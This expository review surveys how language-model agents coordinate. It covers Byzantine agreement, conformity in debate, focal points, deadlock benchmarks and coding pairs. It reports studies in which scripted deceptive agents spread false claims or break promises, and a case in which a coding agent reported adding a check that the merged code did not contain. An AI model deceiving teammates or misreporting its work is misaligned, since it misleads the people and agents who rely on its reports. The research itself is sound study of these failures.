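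Language models are more likely to believe a false report when they see several copies of it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave models false news reports about invented people and let them answer true, false or unsure. The open model phi4 accepted 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11% after one report, 59% after three copies, and 100% when the three reports were worded differently. It accepted none when a note explained that the copies had a single source. Two models that the researchers ran locally ignored the note, so passing on the source helps only if the receiving model uses that information.

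### Byzantine agreement

A faulty agent may also tell different teammates different things. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), describe this as a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution has to meet two conditions:

1. All loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, they follow the order that the commander sent.

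Three participants cannot meet both conditions if one may be a traitor. Suppose the commander tells lieutenant 1 to attack, while lieutenant 2 claims to have heard "retreat". Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether the commander or lieutenant 2 is lying, so he has to attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a lieutenant who hears "retreat" from the commander has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore split two loyal lieutenants by sending each a different order.

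A group of one commander and three lieutenants can tolerate one traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander ordered, then follows the majority of the three orders it has heard. If one lieutenant lies, the two loyal ones have each still heard the true order twice. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three orders, so they reach the same decision.

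Without signed messages, a group needs at least 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f arbitrary faults. Lamport and colleagues prove this by having each of three generals simulate a third of a larger group, so that a solution for 3f participants would also solve the three-general case, which is impossible. With signatures that nobody can forge, a group can tolerate any number of faulty participants. The version without signatures also assumes that every message arrives, that recipients know who sent it, and that they notice when one is missing.

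A team can use the method by letting each agent act as commander for its own report. All the sound agents then hold the same list of reports and can apply the same rule. This guarantees that they agree, but not that their answer is correct. Suppose the running example has three sound agents and one faulty agent that knows the state and always reports the wrong one. The sound agents choose the majority answer, or A in a tie. They always agree, but they are right with probability 0.512 + ½ × 0.384 = 0.704, which is worse than one agent following its own signal.

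Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that a "bad plan" is hard to define. They point out that a few traitors can swing a vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and argue that in that case neither decision is bad. This argument works for a choice between equally sensible plans but, as the example shows, not when only one answer is true.

Agreement also doesn't protect a team when only one agent holds a decisive fact, as in a hidden profile. If that agent lies, the protocol ensures that every agent receives the same lie. In the experiments in *When Truth Is Distributed*, honest teams could pool their evidence, but a single deceptive agent with key evidence did substantial damage. The honest agents sometimes kept repeating its false claims after it had left.

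### Whether language models reach consensus

The 3f + 1 result shows that a suitable procedure exists, but language models that simply talk to one another may not follow it. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents different starting numbers, none better than another, and asked them to settle on one within 50 rounds. Even without faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% with Qwen3-14B and 15.8% with Qwen3-8B, both from 2025. Most failures were timeouts. Telling the Qwen3-14B agents that traitors might be present, when none were, lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

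Filtering out extreme proposals can greatly help honest agents agree when other agents are faulty. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) had 15 honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small 2024 model, try to agree on a number while faulty agents proposed extreme values. With two faulty agents, well within the theoretical limit of seven, the honest agents agreed in 1 of 10 trials at the default setting. When a program first removed the two highest and two lowest proposals each round, they agreed in all 10. The filter was well suited to this attack, and Anand and Pappas note that an adversary proposing moderate values could evade it.

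### Trust between neighbours

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on classic problems from distributed computing, such as electing one leader or forming groups that contain no two neighbours. The main tests used networks of 4 to 16 agents, which could message only their neighbours. The paper concludes from transcripts of Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, all 2025 models, that agents generally accept what their neighbours send. This usually helps the team, but it also spreads errors.

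In one case, four o4-mini agents were all connected to one another and had to pick coordinators so that every connected pair included at least one. They had settled on Jeremy, Douglas and Stephen. In the last round, Jeremy wrongly announced that he was the only link between the others and should be the sole coordinator. Douglas and Stephen believed him and stood down, which left three pairs without a coordinator. Either could have refuted the claim alone, because each agent's instructions listed its neighbours. The fourth agent, Danielle, rejected it on the grounds that two others contradicted it.

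Another failure came from relying on old messages. Two Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, Kyle and Dorothy, had to find partners, and early on each told the other that it was pairing with someone else. Both plans fell through, but neither agent asked the other again, and both finished without a partner. Nobody had lied or misread anything, and one more question would have let them pair up.

Agents also corrected one another without being asked. In a grouping task, an agent named Kayla noticed that two of her neighbours, who were also neighbours of each other, had both chosen group 4, and warned them that one had to change. Grötschla and colleagues do not report how often agents accepted false claims or fixed conflicts, so the transcripts show that both happen, but not which is more common.

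### False promises in a stag hunt

Agents can also send false messages about what they will do. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, tested this with a four-player stag hunt. Each player broadcasts one word, which is not binding and deducts no points, and then hunts stag or hare. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. Otherwise, the stag hunters get 0 and the hare hunters get 3. The main group, Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 (all from 2024), played 20 games of five rounds in each condition.

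With four ordinary players, everyone hunted stag in 77% of rounds. El Mir and colleagues then replaced one player with a script that always broadcast "stag" and always hunted hare. This made it impossible for all four to hunt stag, so the score of 0% follows from the rules. The other three players hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and 38% in the fifth. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually stopped hunting stag permanently after the first betrayal, and they averaged 2.42 points per round. Qwen and Llama usually kept trying and averaged 0.45.

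Continuing to hunt stag is a mistake when one player always defects, but it may be reasonable when that player defects only some of the time. When the scripted player hunted hare in half the rounds, the other three would have averaged 5 points each by always hunting stag, more than the safe 3 from hunting hare. Instead they wavered, all four players hunted stag in only 12% of rounds, and the three ordinary players averaged 2.37 points.

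El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages each player saw, without any scripted defector. The prompt told players about the limits in the "explicit" version but not in the "silent" version.

| Whose messages players see | All hunt stag, explicit | All hunt stag, silent |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| The central player's, who sees all (star) | 0% | 80% |

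They conclude that cooperation collapses because players worry about messages they know they cannot see. But the prompts also differed in other ways. In the explicit version, players were asked to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate. The silent version left out the number of players and the past actions of unseen players. Even when every player saw every message, the two versions gave different results. The experiment therefore shows that the prompt's wording and the history it includes matter a great deal, but it does not isolate the effect of knowing about hidden messages.

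The same problem affects the test that combined a star with a scripted defector. In the explicit star, ordinary players hunted stag 24% of the time with no defector, 28% with one at the edge and 13% with one at the centre. A false promise from the centre seems to do extra harm, but one from the edge made no visible difference.

### Conformity in debate

In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. They often end up agreeing. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) measured how often an agent gives up a correct answer under pressure from its peers. Each agent was tested only on questions it had answered correctly alone, such as what the capital is of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions, Gemma-4-E4B on 25%, Qwen3.6-27B on 39% and Llama-3.1-8B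 on 90%. With only one wrong peer, no model gave in on more than 10% of questions.

To answer that question, a model has to identify Spain, which nobody in the conversation names. Ni and Zou looked for this step in the models' internal activations. In all four models, agents that gave in still represented the original country more strongly than an unrelated one, with their earlier answer hidden from them. Ni and Zou caution that an agent may represent this premise without believing it. Still, an agent can state the majority's answer while retaining the basis for its own, so counting matching answers may overstate how much the agents agree.

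Models can converge on the same answer without seeing each other's answers. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven providers, including Claude Haiku, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, judge whether pieces of code were correct. After one round of debate, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. In a matched comparison, asking the judges to reconsider without showing them anything from their peers produced about 80% of the rise, and showing them their peers' verdicts without the reasoning produced 92%. The seven models therefore seem to share tendencies that lead them to the same verdict when they reconsider. The rise from 39.5% to 95.2% covers only the 291 of 600 pieces of code for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, and those were easier than average. The matched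 comparison used its own set of 280.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, found the same pattern with five copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on multiple-choice questions where the copies disagreed. When asked to reconsider alone, the agents changed 37% of their answers. Of the answers they kept, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer once the agent saw what the others had chosen. Those 960 changes consisted of 349 corrections, 295 new errors and 316 moves from one wrong answer to another. Across all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time both after a full debate and after each agent had reconsidered alone, but debate used 57% more tokens.

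### When acceptance is reasonable

Accepting what others report is often correct. In the running example, an agent that saw B and hears two independent reports of A should switch, because the odds favour A by 4 to 1. Agents that gave in to three unanimous peers in Ni and Zou's test may have been reasoning sensibly, since they had no indication that the peers were scripted. The same is true of Shu's judges, who tended to follow random verdicts presented as their peers' opinions.

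Agents can accept teammates' reports at higher fault rates if the faults are independent. Suppose each teammate has a probability d of being faulty and reporting the wrong state. A report is then right with probability 0.8(1 − d), and the agent that saw B should still switch after two reports of A if d is below 1/6, or about 17%. If the two teammates are always faulty together or sound together, the limit drops to about 11%. Trusting teammates is therefore a good policy where faults are rare and independent, but riskier in a team of identical copies, because one misleading document could deceive them all.

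Some evidence supports the policy. Hao, Wu and colleagues found that when at least one peer had the right answer, GPT-4o agents were about 9 percentage points more likely to adopt a correction than a new error, after adjusting for how many peers backed the original answer. When they tried to suppress the adoption of peers' answers, they blocked good changes along with bad ones and did not detectably improve accuracy. This result and the timeouts caused by merely warning agents about traitors suggest that general suspicion is not a good remedy.

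But the models' trust does not closely follow the reliability of what they hear. When Qwen3.5-4B's own earlier answer was hidden from it, it gave in to its peers 89% of the time, up from 8%, although their claims were no better supported. The agents Douglas and Stephen accepted a claim that their own instructions contradicted. An agent that trusts its teammates by default can still check each message against what it already knows, which takes little effort.

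Outside checks are more useful before agents see one another's verdicts. Shu tested this by running part of each program's test suite and replacing one judge's vote with the result. Before the debate, 8 of 2,037 possible substitutions corrected the verdict, all involving two pieces of code. After one round of debate, no substitution changed a verdict, because hardly any verdict was still close enough for one vote to matter.

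## How agents choose compatible actions at the same moment

Two agents can believe every report they receive and still fail to act together, because neither can be sure that its own last message arrived. Suppose they must restart two halves of a database at the same moment, because restarting only one half corrupts the data, but the network between them sometimes loses messages. Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem, after a version in which two generals must attack a camp together and the enemy may capture any messenger.

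### Why no number of confirmations is enough

Agent 1 proposes restarting at noon. It should not restart unless agent 2 received the proposal, so agent 2 sends a confirmation. Agent 2 then cannot tell whether its confirmation arrived, so agent 1 confirms receiving it, and so on.

No plan can end this exchange safely. Suppose a plan ensures that no agent ever restarts alone and that none restarts if no message gets through.

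1. Take any run in which both agents restart, and consider the last message that arrived.
2. Its sender heard nothing afterwards, so it could not tell whether the message arrived. If the network had lost that message and all later ones, the sender would still have restarted.
3. Since no agent restarts alone, the other agent would have restarted too. Both therefore also restart in a run with one fewer delivered message.
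4. Repeating this argument removes every message, so both agents restart even when nothing gets through. That breaks the second condition.

A plan that meets both conditions therefore never lets the agents restart at all.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains the problem in terms of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Perfectly safe joint action requires common knowledge. If the plan rules out restarting alone, an agent that restarts knows that the other is restarting too, so when both restart, both know it. Both also know that the plan works this way, so each knows that the other knows, and so on. Each delivered message adds only one level of this knowledge, but a public event that both agents can see each other watching creates every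 level at once.

### The electronic mail game

Agents that accept some risk can get stuck in the same way, as Ariel Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game*. A simplified version of the game explains why.

A fault occurs with probability below ½, and only agent 1 can see it. If both agents repair a fault, each earns 1. An agent that repairs alone, or repairs when nothing is wrong, loses 2. An agent that waits gets 0. When there is a fault, agent 1's computer automatically sends a message to agent 2's computer, and each computer automatically confirms every message it receives until the network loses one. Each message has a 10% chance of being lost. Each agent then sees how many messages its own computer sent and decides whether to repair or wait.

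- If agent 1 sees no fault, it waits.
- If agent 2 has received nothing, there is probably no fault, so it waits too.
- If agent 1 sent a message and received no confirmation, either the message was lost (probability 0.1) or it arrived and the confirmation was lost (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that agent 2 received nothing, and is waiting, is 0.1/0.19, or 53%. Repairing pays at most 0.47 − 2 × 0.53 = −0.58 on average, so agent 1 waits.
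- If agent 2 received one message but no reply to its confirmation, the same calculation applies to it, and so on up the chain.

Neither agent ever repairs the fault, no matter how many messages get through. The argument proceeds step by step, like the one that ruled out investing in the global game. Rubinstein found it hard to believe that a real player with 17 messages on the screen would not attempt the repair.

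The agents do much better without confirmations. Suppose agent 1 sends a single message and always repairs a fault, and agent 2 repairs if the message arrives. Agent 1 earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on average and agent 2 earns 1 whenever it repairs, so neither would gain by waiting. They both repair in 90% of faults. Sending three copies of the message raises this to 99.9% if each copy is lost independently.

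Confirmations do harm here because a missing one makes agent 1 less sure that agent 2 heard its message. Before sending the message, agent 1 sees a 10% risk that agent 2 will not hear it. If no confirmation arrives, agent 1 raises that estimate to 53%. Agent 1 still can't be certain without confirmations, since even when it sends three copies of the message, it repairs alone in one fault out of 1,000. At that rate, repairing is worth the risk unless the loss from acting alone is about 1,000 times the gain from a joint repair.

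### Matching without messages

Sometimes agents have no way to communicate, or no time to do so. Some tasks then require them to make the same choice, such as going to one meeting point, while others require different choices, such as each taking different faults from a list.

In one matching game, the agents prefer different matches. If both choose A, agent 1 earns 3 and agent 2 earns 2. If both choose B, agent 1 earns 2 and agent 2 earns 3. If their choices differ, both earn nothing. "Both A" and "both B" are equilibria, and there is also a mixed equilibrium in which both randomise. If agent 2 chooses A with probability q, agent 1 expects 3q from A and 2(1 − q) from B, which are equal at q = 0.4. By the same calculation, agent 1 chooses A with probability 0.6. In this mixed equilibrium, they match only 48% of the time, and each earns 1.2 on average.

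If two copies of one model both pick A, they earn 3 and 2, so even the less favoured copy earns more than 1.2. But being copies does not guarantee a match. They will match if both choose the first option on the list, but if each chooses the option that pays it more, one will pick A and the other B, and both will earn nothing.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on games like this. Two were hosted models from 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and the other 11 were open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers gave two copies of a model the payoff table, told each that the other player was the same model, and instructed it to maximise its own reward. Each copy then chose once, without communicating. The two-player tests covered seven types of game with 2 to 10 actions, and each game ran 12 to 30 times.

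A score of 0 means that the agents did as well as in the symmetric equilibrium with the lowest payoff, 1 means the best joint result and −1 the worst. In the game above, matching 74% of the time would score 0.5. Gemini reached 1.00 in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, which included games where the players prefer different matches. Most open models scored above 0 when the best result required the agents to make the same choice, but several scored below −0.5, much worse than randomising, when it required different choices. Larger open models did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

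Sinishaw and colleagues also tested the open models in games between two teams of two or three agents. With three actions to choose from, nearly every model scored below 0 in nearly every type of game. The researchers left out the hosted models because of the cost, so it is unknown whether those models' success extends to larger groups.

The researchers rotated the action labels so that a preference for the first option wouldn't look like coordination. But if both copies see the same rotated list, a shared preference for the first option still produces a match. Rotation then changes which option they match on, which lowers the score only if some matches are worth less than others.

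### Focal points

People who can't communicate often manage to make the same choice by picking an option that stands out. Thomas Schelling called such options focal points. If two people are offered a prize for naming the same number between 1 and 100, they tend to say 1, 50 or 100, although any shared number would win.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, compared more than 20 models with people on 28 multiple-choice questions. The human answers came from experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham with about 50 participants each. The measure is the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If mⱼ of n players choose option j, the coordination index is

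CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

If ten players choose among four options and split 7, 1, 1 and 1, the index is 42/90, or 0.47, compared with an expected 0.25 if they chose at random. Multiplying the index by the number of options makes questions with different numbers of options comparable, because the expected value for random choice is then always 1.

Players answered under three instructions: pick any option, guess what another player would pick, or try to coordinate with another player. The main comparison used five Llama and Qwen models from 2024 and two sizes of GPT-oss from 2025. The models agreed with each other more than people did when picking any option, but their lead narrowed when they had to guess or coordinate. They stayed competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions.

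Players who are only picking have no reason to match anyone, so their agreement comes from shared habit. This makes the picking results the baseline for interpreting the others, and an ability to coordinate would show up only as agreement above it. A high index under the coordination instruction alone could come from either habit or an ability to coordinate. The models had less of an advantage when coordination was the aim.

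More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long rationale and then chose the first option on the list. Aharon and colleagues shuffled the list between runs, so players who saw different orders would disagree. Asking for the option most salient to people also had little effect, but asking for the most culturally relevant one raised the models' coordination to the human level or above. On the Nottingham questions, the models had favoured options in the middle, while people used a wider range of cues. Models from a single family agreed more than a mixed group because their answers were less varied.

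A bargaining game tested whether players could match their choices when their interests partly conflicted. Two players assign each disk on a board to themselves or to the other player. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if not, both lose a fifth of it. Playing against recorded human choices, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B both earned about 28.5 on average, but the human player's average payoff was 18.8 with the smaller model and 32.0 with the larger one. The larger model thus avoided disputes without lowering its own payoff.

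### Choosing different roles

Shared habits are a disadvantage when each agent has to do something different. Suppose n agents must divide n tasks, one each, and every agent chooses at random. Of the nⁿ equally likely combinations, n! give each agent a different task, so the probability of success is

n!/nⁿ,

which is 0.5 for two agents, 0.22 for three and 0.09 for four.

No other common rule for randomising does better. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that if N agents choose independently from the same distribution over K targets, they all choose different ones with probability at most

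(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

When there are as many targets as agents, this equals n!/nⁿ.

Identical deterministic agents with identical inputs never choose different tasks, because they all compute the same choice. Retrying does not help, because after a collision they all see the same result and again choose alike. Agents that randomise can eventually choose different tasks. Two agents choosing at random between two tasks have a 50% chance of colliding in each round, so 97% of such pairs have separated within five rounds.

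Sinishaw and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the games that required different choices. Under the bound, two copies with identical prompts could not have scored that high, so their prompts must have differed. The copies acted as Player 1 and Player 2, and that difference would have been enough.

### Deadlock at the dining table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests role splitting with the dining philosophers problem, a classic problem in concurrent computing. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If every agent picks up its left fork, no forks are left and nobody can eat, which is called a deadlock.

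The tests used five models from 2025, with 20 or 30 episodes per condition and up to 30 steps per episode. Agents could grab a fork, release what they held, or wait. They did not communicate.

| Agents | Deadlock, all act at once | Deadlock, agents take turns | Meals per step, all act at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 0.44 |
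| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 0.15 |
| Random legal actions | 13% | 0% | 0.30 |

Agents that acted at random deadlocked least often, although their difference from GPT-5.2 is within the test's margin of error. But they served fewer meals than three of the models, so a low deadlock rate does not by itself mean good coordination. Claude's 60% deadlock rate when taking turns reflects a different kind of failure, in which its agents spent about 36% of their actions waiting and ran out of time, which the benchmark also counts as deadlock.

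Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with all agents still acting at once.

| Change | Deadlock |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Prompt leaves out the goal | 100% |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% |
| Three rounds | 0% |
| Five rounds | 5% |
| Instruction to consider what the others will do | 5% |
| Instruction to wait a random time before grabbing | 0% |
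| Rule that even seats grab right first and odd seats grab left first | 0% |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% |

One round of messages probably fails because the agents all write at the same moment, from equivalent positions. They learn that they have the same plan but cannot agree on who should switch. With three rounds they can agree, and the agents did what they had announced 76% of the time. Remembering earlier steps did not help.

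The larger table deadlocks less often partly because all ten forks must be in use, with no agent holding two, before it can deadlock. The deadlock rate for random agents also fell, from 13% to zero. But Gemini's meals per agent rose almost fourfold, so the larger table did make the task easier for it.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate. Their results support the importance of the protocol but don't justify dismissing capability. Deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 90% under the same protocol, and they tried most of the protocol changes only on Gemini.

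### Random numbers and labels

The successful instructions all make the agents differ in some way, either through chance or through a label such as a seat number.

Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, study teams trained by reinforcement learning in which every agent runs the same policy, a common way to reduce training effort. At each step, every agent draws a random number and broadcasts it. The numbers rank the agents, and each agent ignores information about teammates ranked below it. Agents with the same policy can then act differently.

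To divide tasks, identical agents need separate random draws that all of them can compare. A single random number that everyone sees would not be enough, because the agents would all respond to it in the same way. If three agents each broadcast two random bits, their draws all differ with probability ¾ × ½ = 0.375, and with eight bits this rises to 98.8%. Patil and colleagues prove that the chance of dividing n tasks among n identical agents equals the chance that their random bits determine an order.

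In a game that rewards two agents only for choosing different actions, the ranking method succeeded every time, while methods with a deterministic policy succeeded about half the time. The ranking method also solved a version with three agents and three actions when trained on that version, but not when trained with only two agents. Unstructured noise makes agents differ but does not determine which agent should do what, and replacing the ranking with it cut the win rate to zero in a combat game based on StarCraft.

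Agents with different labels can choose compatible actions without random draws. Yuan and colleagues tested this in DivvyBench, where two agents have ten steps to collect eight targets without exchanging messages. Some targets count only if exactly one agent picks them, and others only if both agents pick them in the same step. An episode succeeds only if the team collects all eight. The agents were copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, released in February 2026, and their prompts differed only in labeling one Leader and the other Follower.

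The proposed prompting method, Theory of Scene, has each agent ask whether the scene and the agents' labels already divide the work, and whether each target needs one agent or both. The agent then puts the targets in a standard order, works out a division for the whole team, and takes the part assigned to its label. The table compares this method with a plain prompt and with a prompt that has each agent predict its partner's next move and respond to it. Each number in the table is based on 150 episodes.

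| Prompt | Targets to divide | Targets to take together | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Predict the partner | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

Predicting the partner works badly when agents have to divide the targets, which is when it matters most. The predictions were right only about 30% of the time in that case, compared with more than 90% when the agents had to choose the same target. An agent paired with a copy of itself predicts that the copy will choose the agent's own first preference, so it avoids that target. The copy does the same, and both may then collide on their second preference.

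The agents needed distinct labels to divide targets between them. When their descriptions were identical and the model's output had no randomness, Theory of Scene succeeded in only 0.7% of episodes that required this division. Calling the agents A0 and A1 raised the success rate to 92.7%, and calling them Leader and Follower raised it to 100%. Making the output more random raised the rate for unlabelled agents to at most 12.7%. When the agents had to take targets together, they needed no labels and collected every target in every episode.

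Theory of Scene is itself a convention, since both agents receive the same instructions, including to use a standard order. The result still isn't trivial, because agents kept acting on their predictions when the same instructions were added to the prompt that predicts the partner. Adding them raised success at dividing targets from 72.7% to 88.7% but lowered success at taking them together from 86.7% to 68.7%.

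A task that does not obviously involve splitting roles may also require a label. In another of their tests, agents harvest from a shared resource that regrows. With 100 agents, the sustainable harvest is half a unit each, but agents can take only whole units. Half of them must therefore take one unit and the other half nothing, which they cannot arrange if they all reason and act alike.

### Ability or an effect of testing copies

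Copies of one model can score well in matching games without reasoning about their partner, so the dispute over whether shared habit counts as coordination also applies to tests on them.

One argument that such success is an ability rests on superrationality, the idea that an agent can predict its partner by examining its own reasoning if it knows the partner reasons exactly as it does. Sinishaw and colleagues cite this idea to explain why copies do well in games that reward matching. But every copy in their tests knew that it was playing a copy, so the scores do not show whether knowing this helped.

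*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one agent, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and another, Bob, has to guess which. A right guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal without losing points by switching a light on or off, or give up 5 points to remove a wall and let Bob see the animal. Either agent can also end the game for a small reward. The light works perfectly if both agents use the same code, but they have no reason to prefer "on means cat" to "on means dog". If Bob is equally likely to use either, guessing from the light earns 0 on average, while removing the wall guarantees a net 5 points.

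Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the code "on means cat". It did well with a copy of itself but badly with other models. In one game with GPT-5.2, Gemini acknowledged that there was no inherent reason to choose either code but still used its own, while GPT-5.2 treated the opposite code as the natural one. On average, mixed pairs scored well below the 5 points they could have earned by removing the wall.

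Hayler and colleagues then told agents that their partner was an identical copy, and this made coordination worse. The agents acted as if copies must share a code, although they had none. GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Otherwise it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, had nearly always removed the wall on seeing a dog, but now did so only about half the time.

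These findings are consistent with the high scores of Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. The models were different, and in a payoff table one result is often best for both players, while nothing in the light game favours either code. Telling a model that its partner is a copy helps only if the model would give the same answer every time.

Results from newer models are inconclusive. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often with more reasoning, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

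A better sign of ability would be adapting to the partner, such as using a private code with a copy and the safe option with a stranger. Gemini 3 Pro used its own code even though it was told in its prompt that the test would pair it with other agents and that it should do well with them. Partner-swap tests, covered later, build on this distinction.

A small change to the task can also reveal that agents were relying on a habit. In DivvyBench, the plain prompt succeeded in 96.7% of episodes with targets to take together, apparently because both agents started at the top of the same list. When one agent saw the list in reverse order, success fell to zero. Theory of Scene still succeeded in 93.3% of episodes, often because the agents sorted the names alphabetically. But alphabetical order depends on the language. Hayler and colleagues note that "cat" comes before "dog" in English, while the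 German "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat).

A habit can be enough to coordinate a team made up entirely of copies of one model, as long as the task stays the same, but it can fail when the team includes another model. In one test, agents could choose either a lever paying 1.01 or one marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the better-paying lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, so the two models would not match if paired.

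Differences between models can help when agents need to divide work. Yuan and colleagues paired Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with Gemma-4-26B and gave both the same prompt. The next table gives success rates in DivvyBench. The focal-point prompt asks for the option that stands out. The rule against arbitrary conventions comes from Hayler and colleagues.

| Prompt | Divide: two Qwen | Divide: two Gemma | Divide: one of each | Together: two Qwen | Together: two Gemma | Together: one of each |
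|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40.7% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 96.7% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Focal point | 47.3% | 34.0% | 65.3% | 42.0% | 86.7% | 58.0% |
| No arbitrary conventions | 57.3% | 94.0% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 91.3% | 77.3% |
| Predict the partner | 72.7% | 66.7% | 78.7% | 86.7% | 100% | 97.3% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With three of the four other prompts, the mixed pair divided targets better than either pair of copies, although the gain for the plain prompt is within the test's error. The mixed pair always scored between the two pairs of copies at taking targets together. Yuan and colleagues say the mixed pair improved results under the rule against arbitrary conventions because a second model broke the deadlock. But two copies of Gemma did at least as well with that rule, so the improvement may instead come from Gemma applying it better.

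Under that rule, an agent avoids any signal or role that it could swap for an equally good alternative. In the light game, the rule led mixed pairs to remove the wall consistently and collect their 5 points. But it also kept agents choosing the safe option in games where they could have built up a convention as they played.

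## Teams working in shared code and shared worlds

In most of the matching and role-splitting games, agents chose simultaneously and the situation didn't change. In longer tasks, each action changes the situation for the other agents, so correct observations keep going out of date.

Suppose two programmers start from the same copy of a program. One renames a function and updates every call to it. Meanwhile, the other writes a new feature that calls the function by its old name. Each version works on its own. The merging software finds no conflict, because the programmers edited different lines, but the combined program fails when the new feature calls the function by its old name.

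The damage is harder to notice when no name changes. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a shop that keeps its prices in a database. One agent speeds up lookups by keeping a copy of each price, and makes the existing update function delete the copy when the price changes. Another agent adds a bulk update that writes straight to the database. After a bulk update cuts a price from 100 to 80, a lookup still returns 100.

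The running example shows how quickly information can age. If the state has a probability q of switching at each step, a signal that was right with probability 0.8 is still right after t steps with probability

½ + 0.3(1 − 2q)ᵗ.

With q = 0.1, this is 74% after one step and about 60% after five. But when a teammate causes the change, the team still has the current information, because that teammate knows what it did and can tell the others in a message.

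### Coding pairs and single agents

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two coding agents can coordinate when neither sees the other's assignment. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, the agents start from the same code and each has to add one feature. The researchers wrote a joint solution for each group of features, so every task can be solved, but in 77% of tasks the separate reference solutions conflict.

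Each agent works on its own copy of the code and cannot see its partner's edits, though the two can message each other at any time. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass.

A solo baseline, in which one agent adds both features, helps separate coordination failures from programming failures. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, succeeded in about 25% of tasks as pairs, roughly half their solo rate. MiniMax-M2 showed a similarly large gap. Two Qwen3 models had smaller gaps, but they also did much worse alone, which left less room for a drop.

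Part of the gap comes from the merge, since a single agent has no second set of changes to conflict with. Four of the five models produced significantly fewer merge conflicts when the agents could message each other. But messaging did not detectably raise any model's success rate, even though agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on it. Khatua and colleagues explain that agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. One pair divided the lines correctly but failed because the agents never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

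To find out what went wrong, the researchers read 50 failed attempts and assigned each a main cause:

- Wrong expectations about the partner (42%). One agent explained where it would insert a block of shared settings, and its partner carried on as if the block would not exist.
- Broken commitments (32%). An agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code did not contain the check.
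- Poor messages (26%). An agent asked its partner to choose between two approaches and got no answer.

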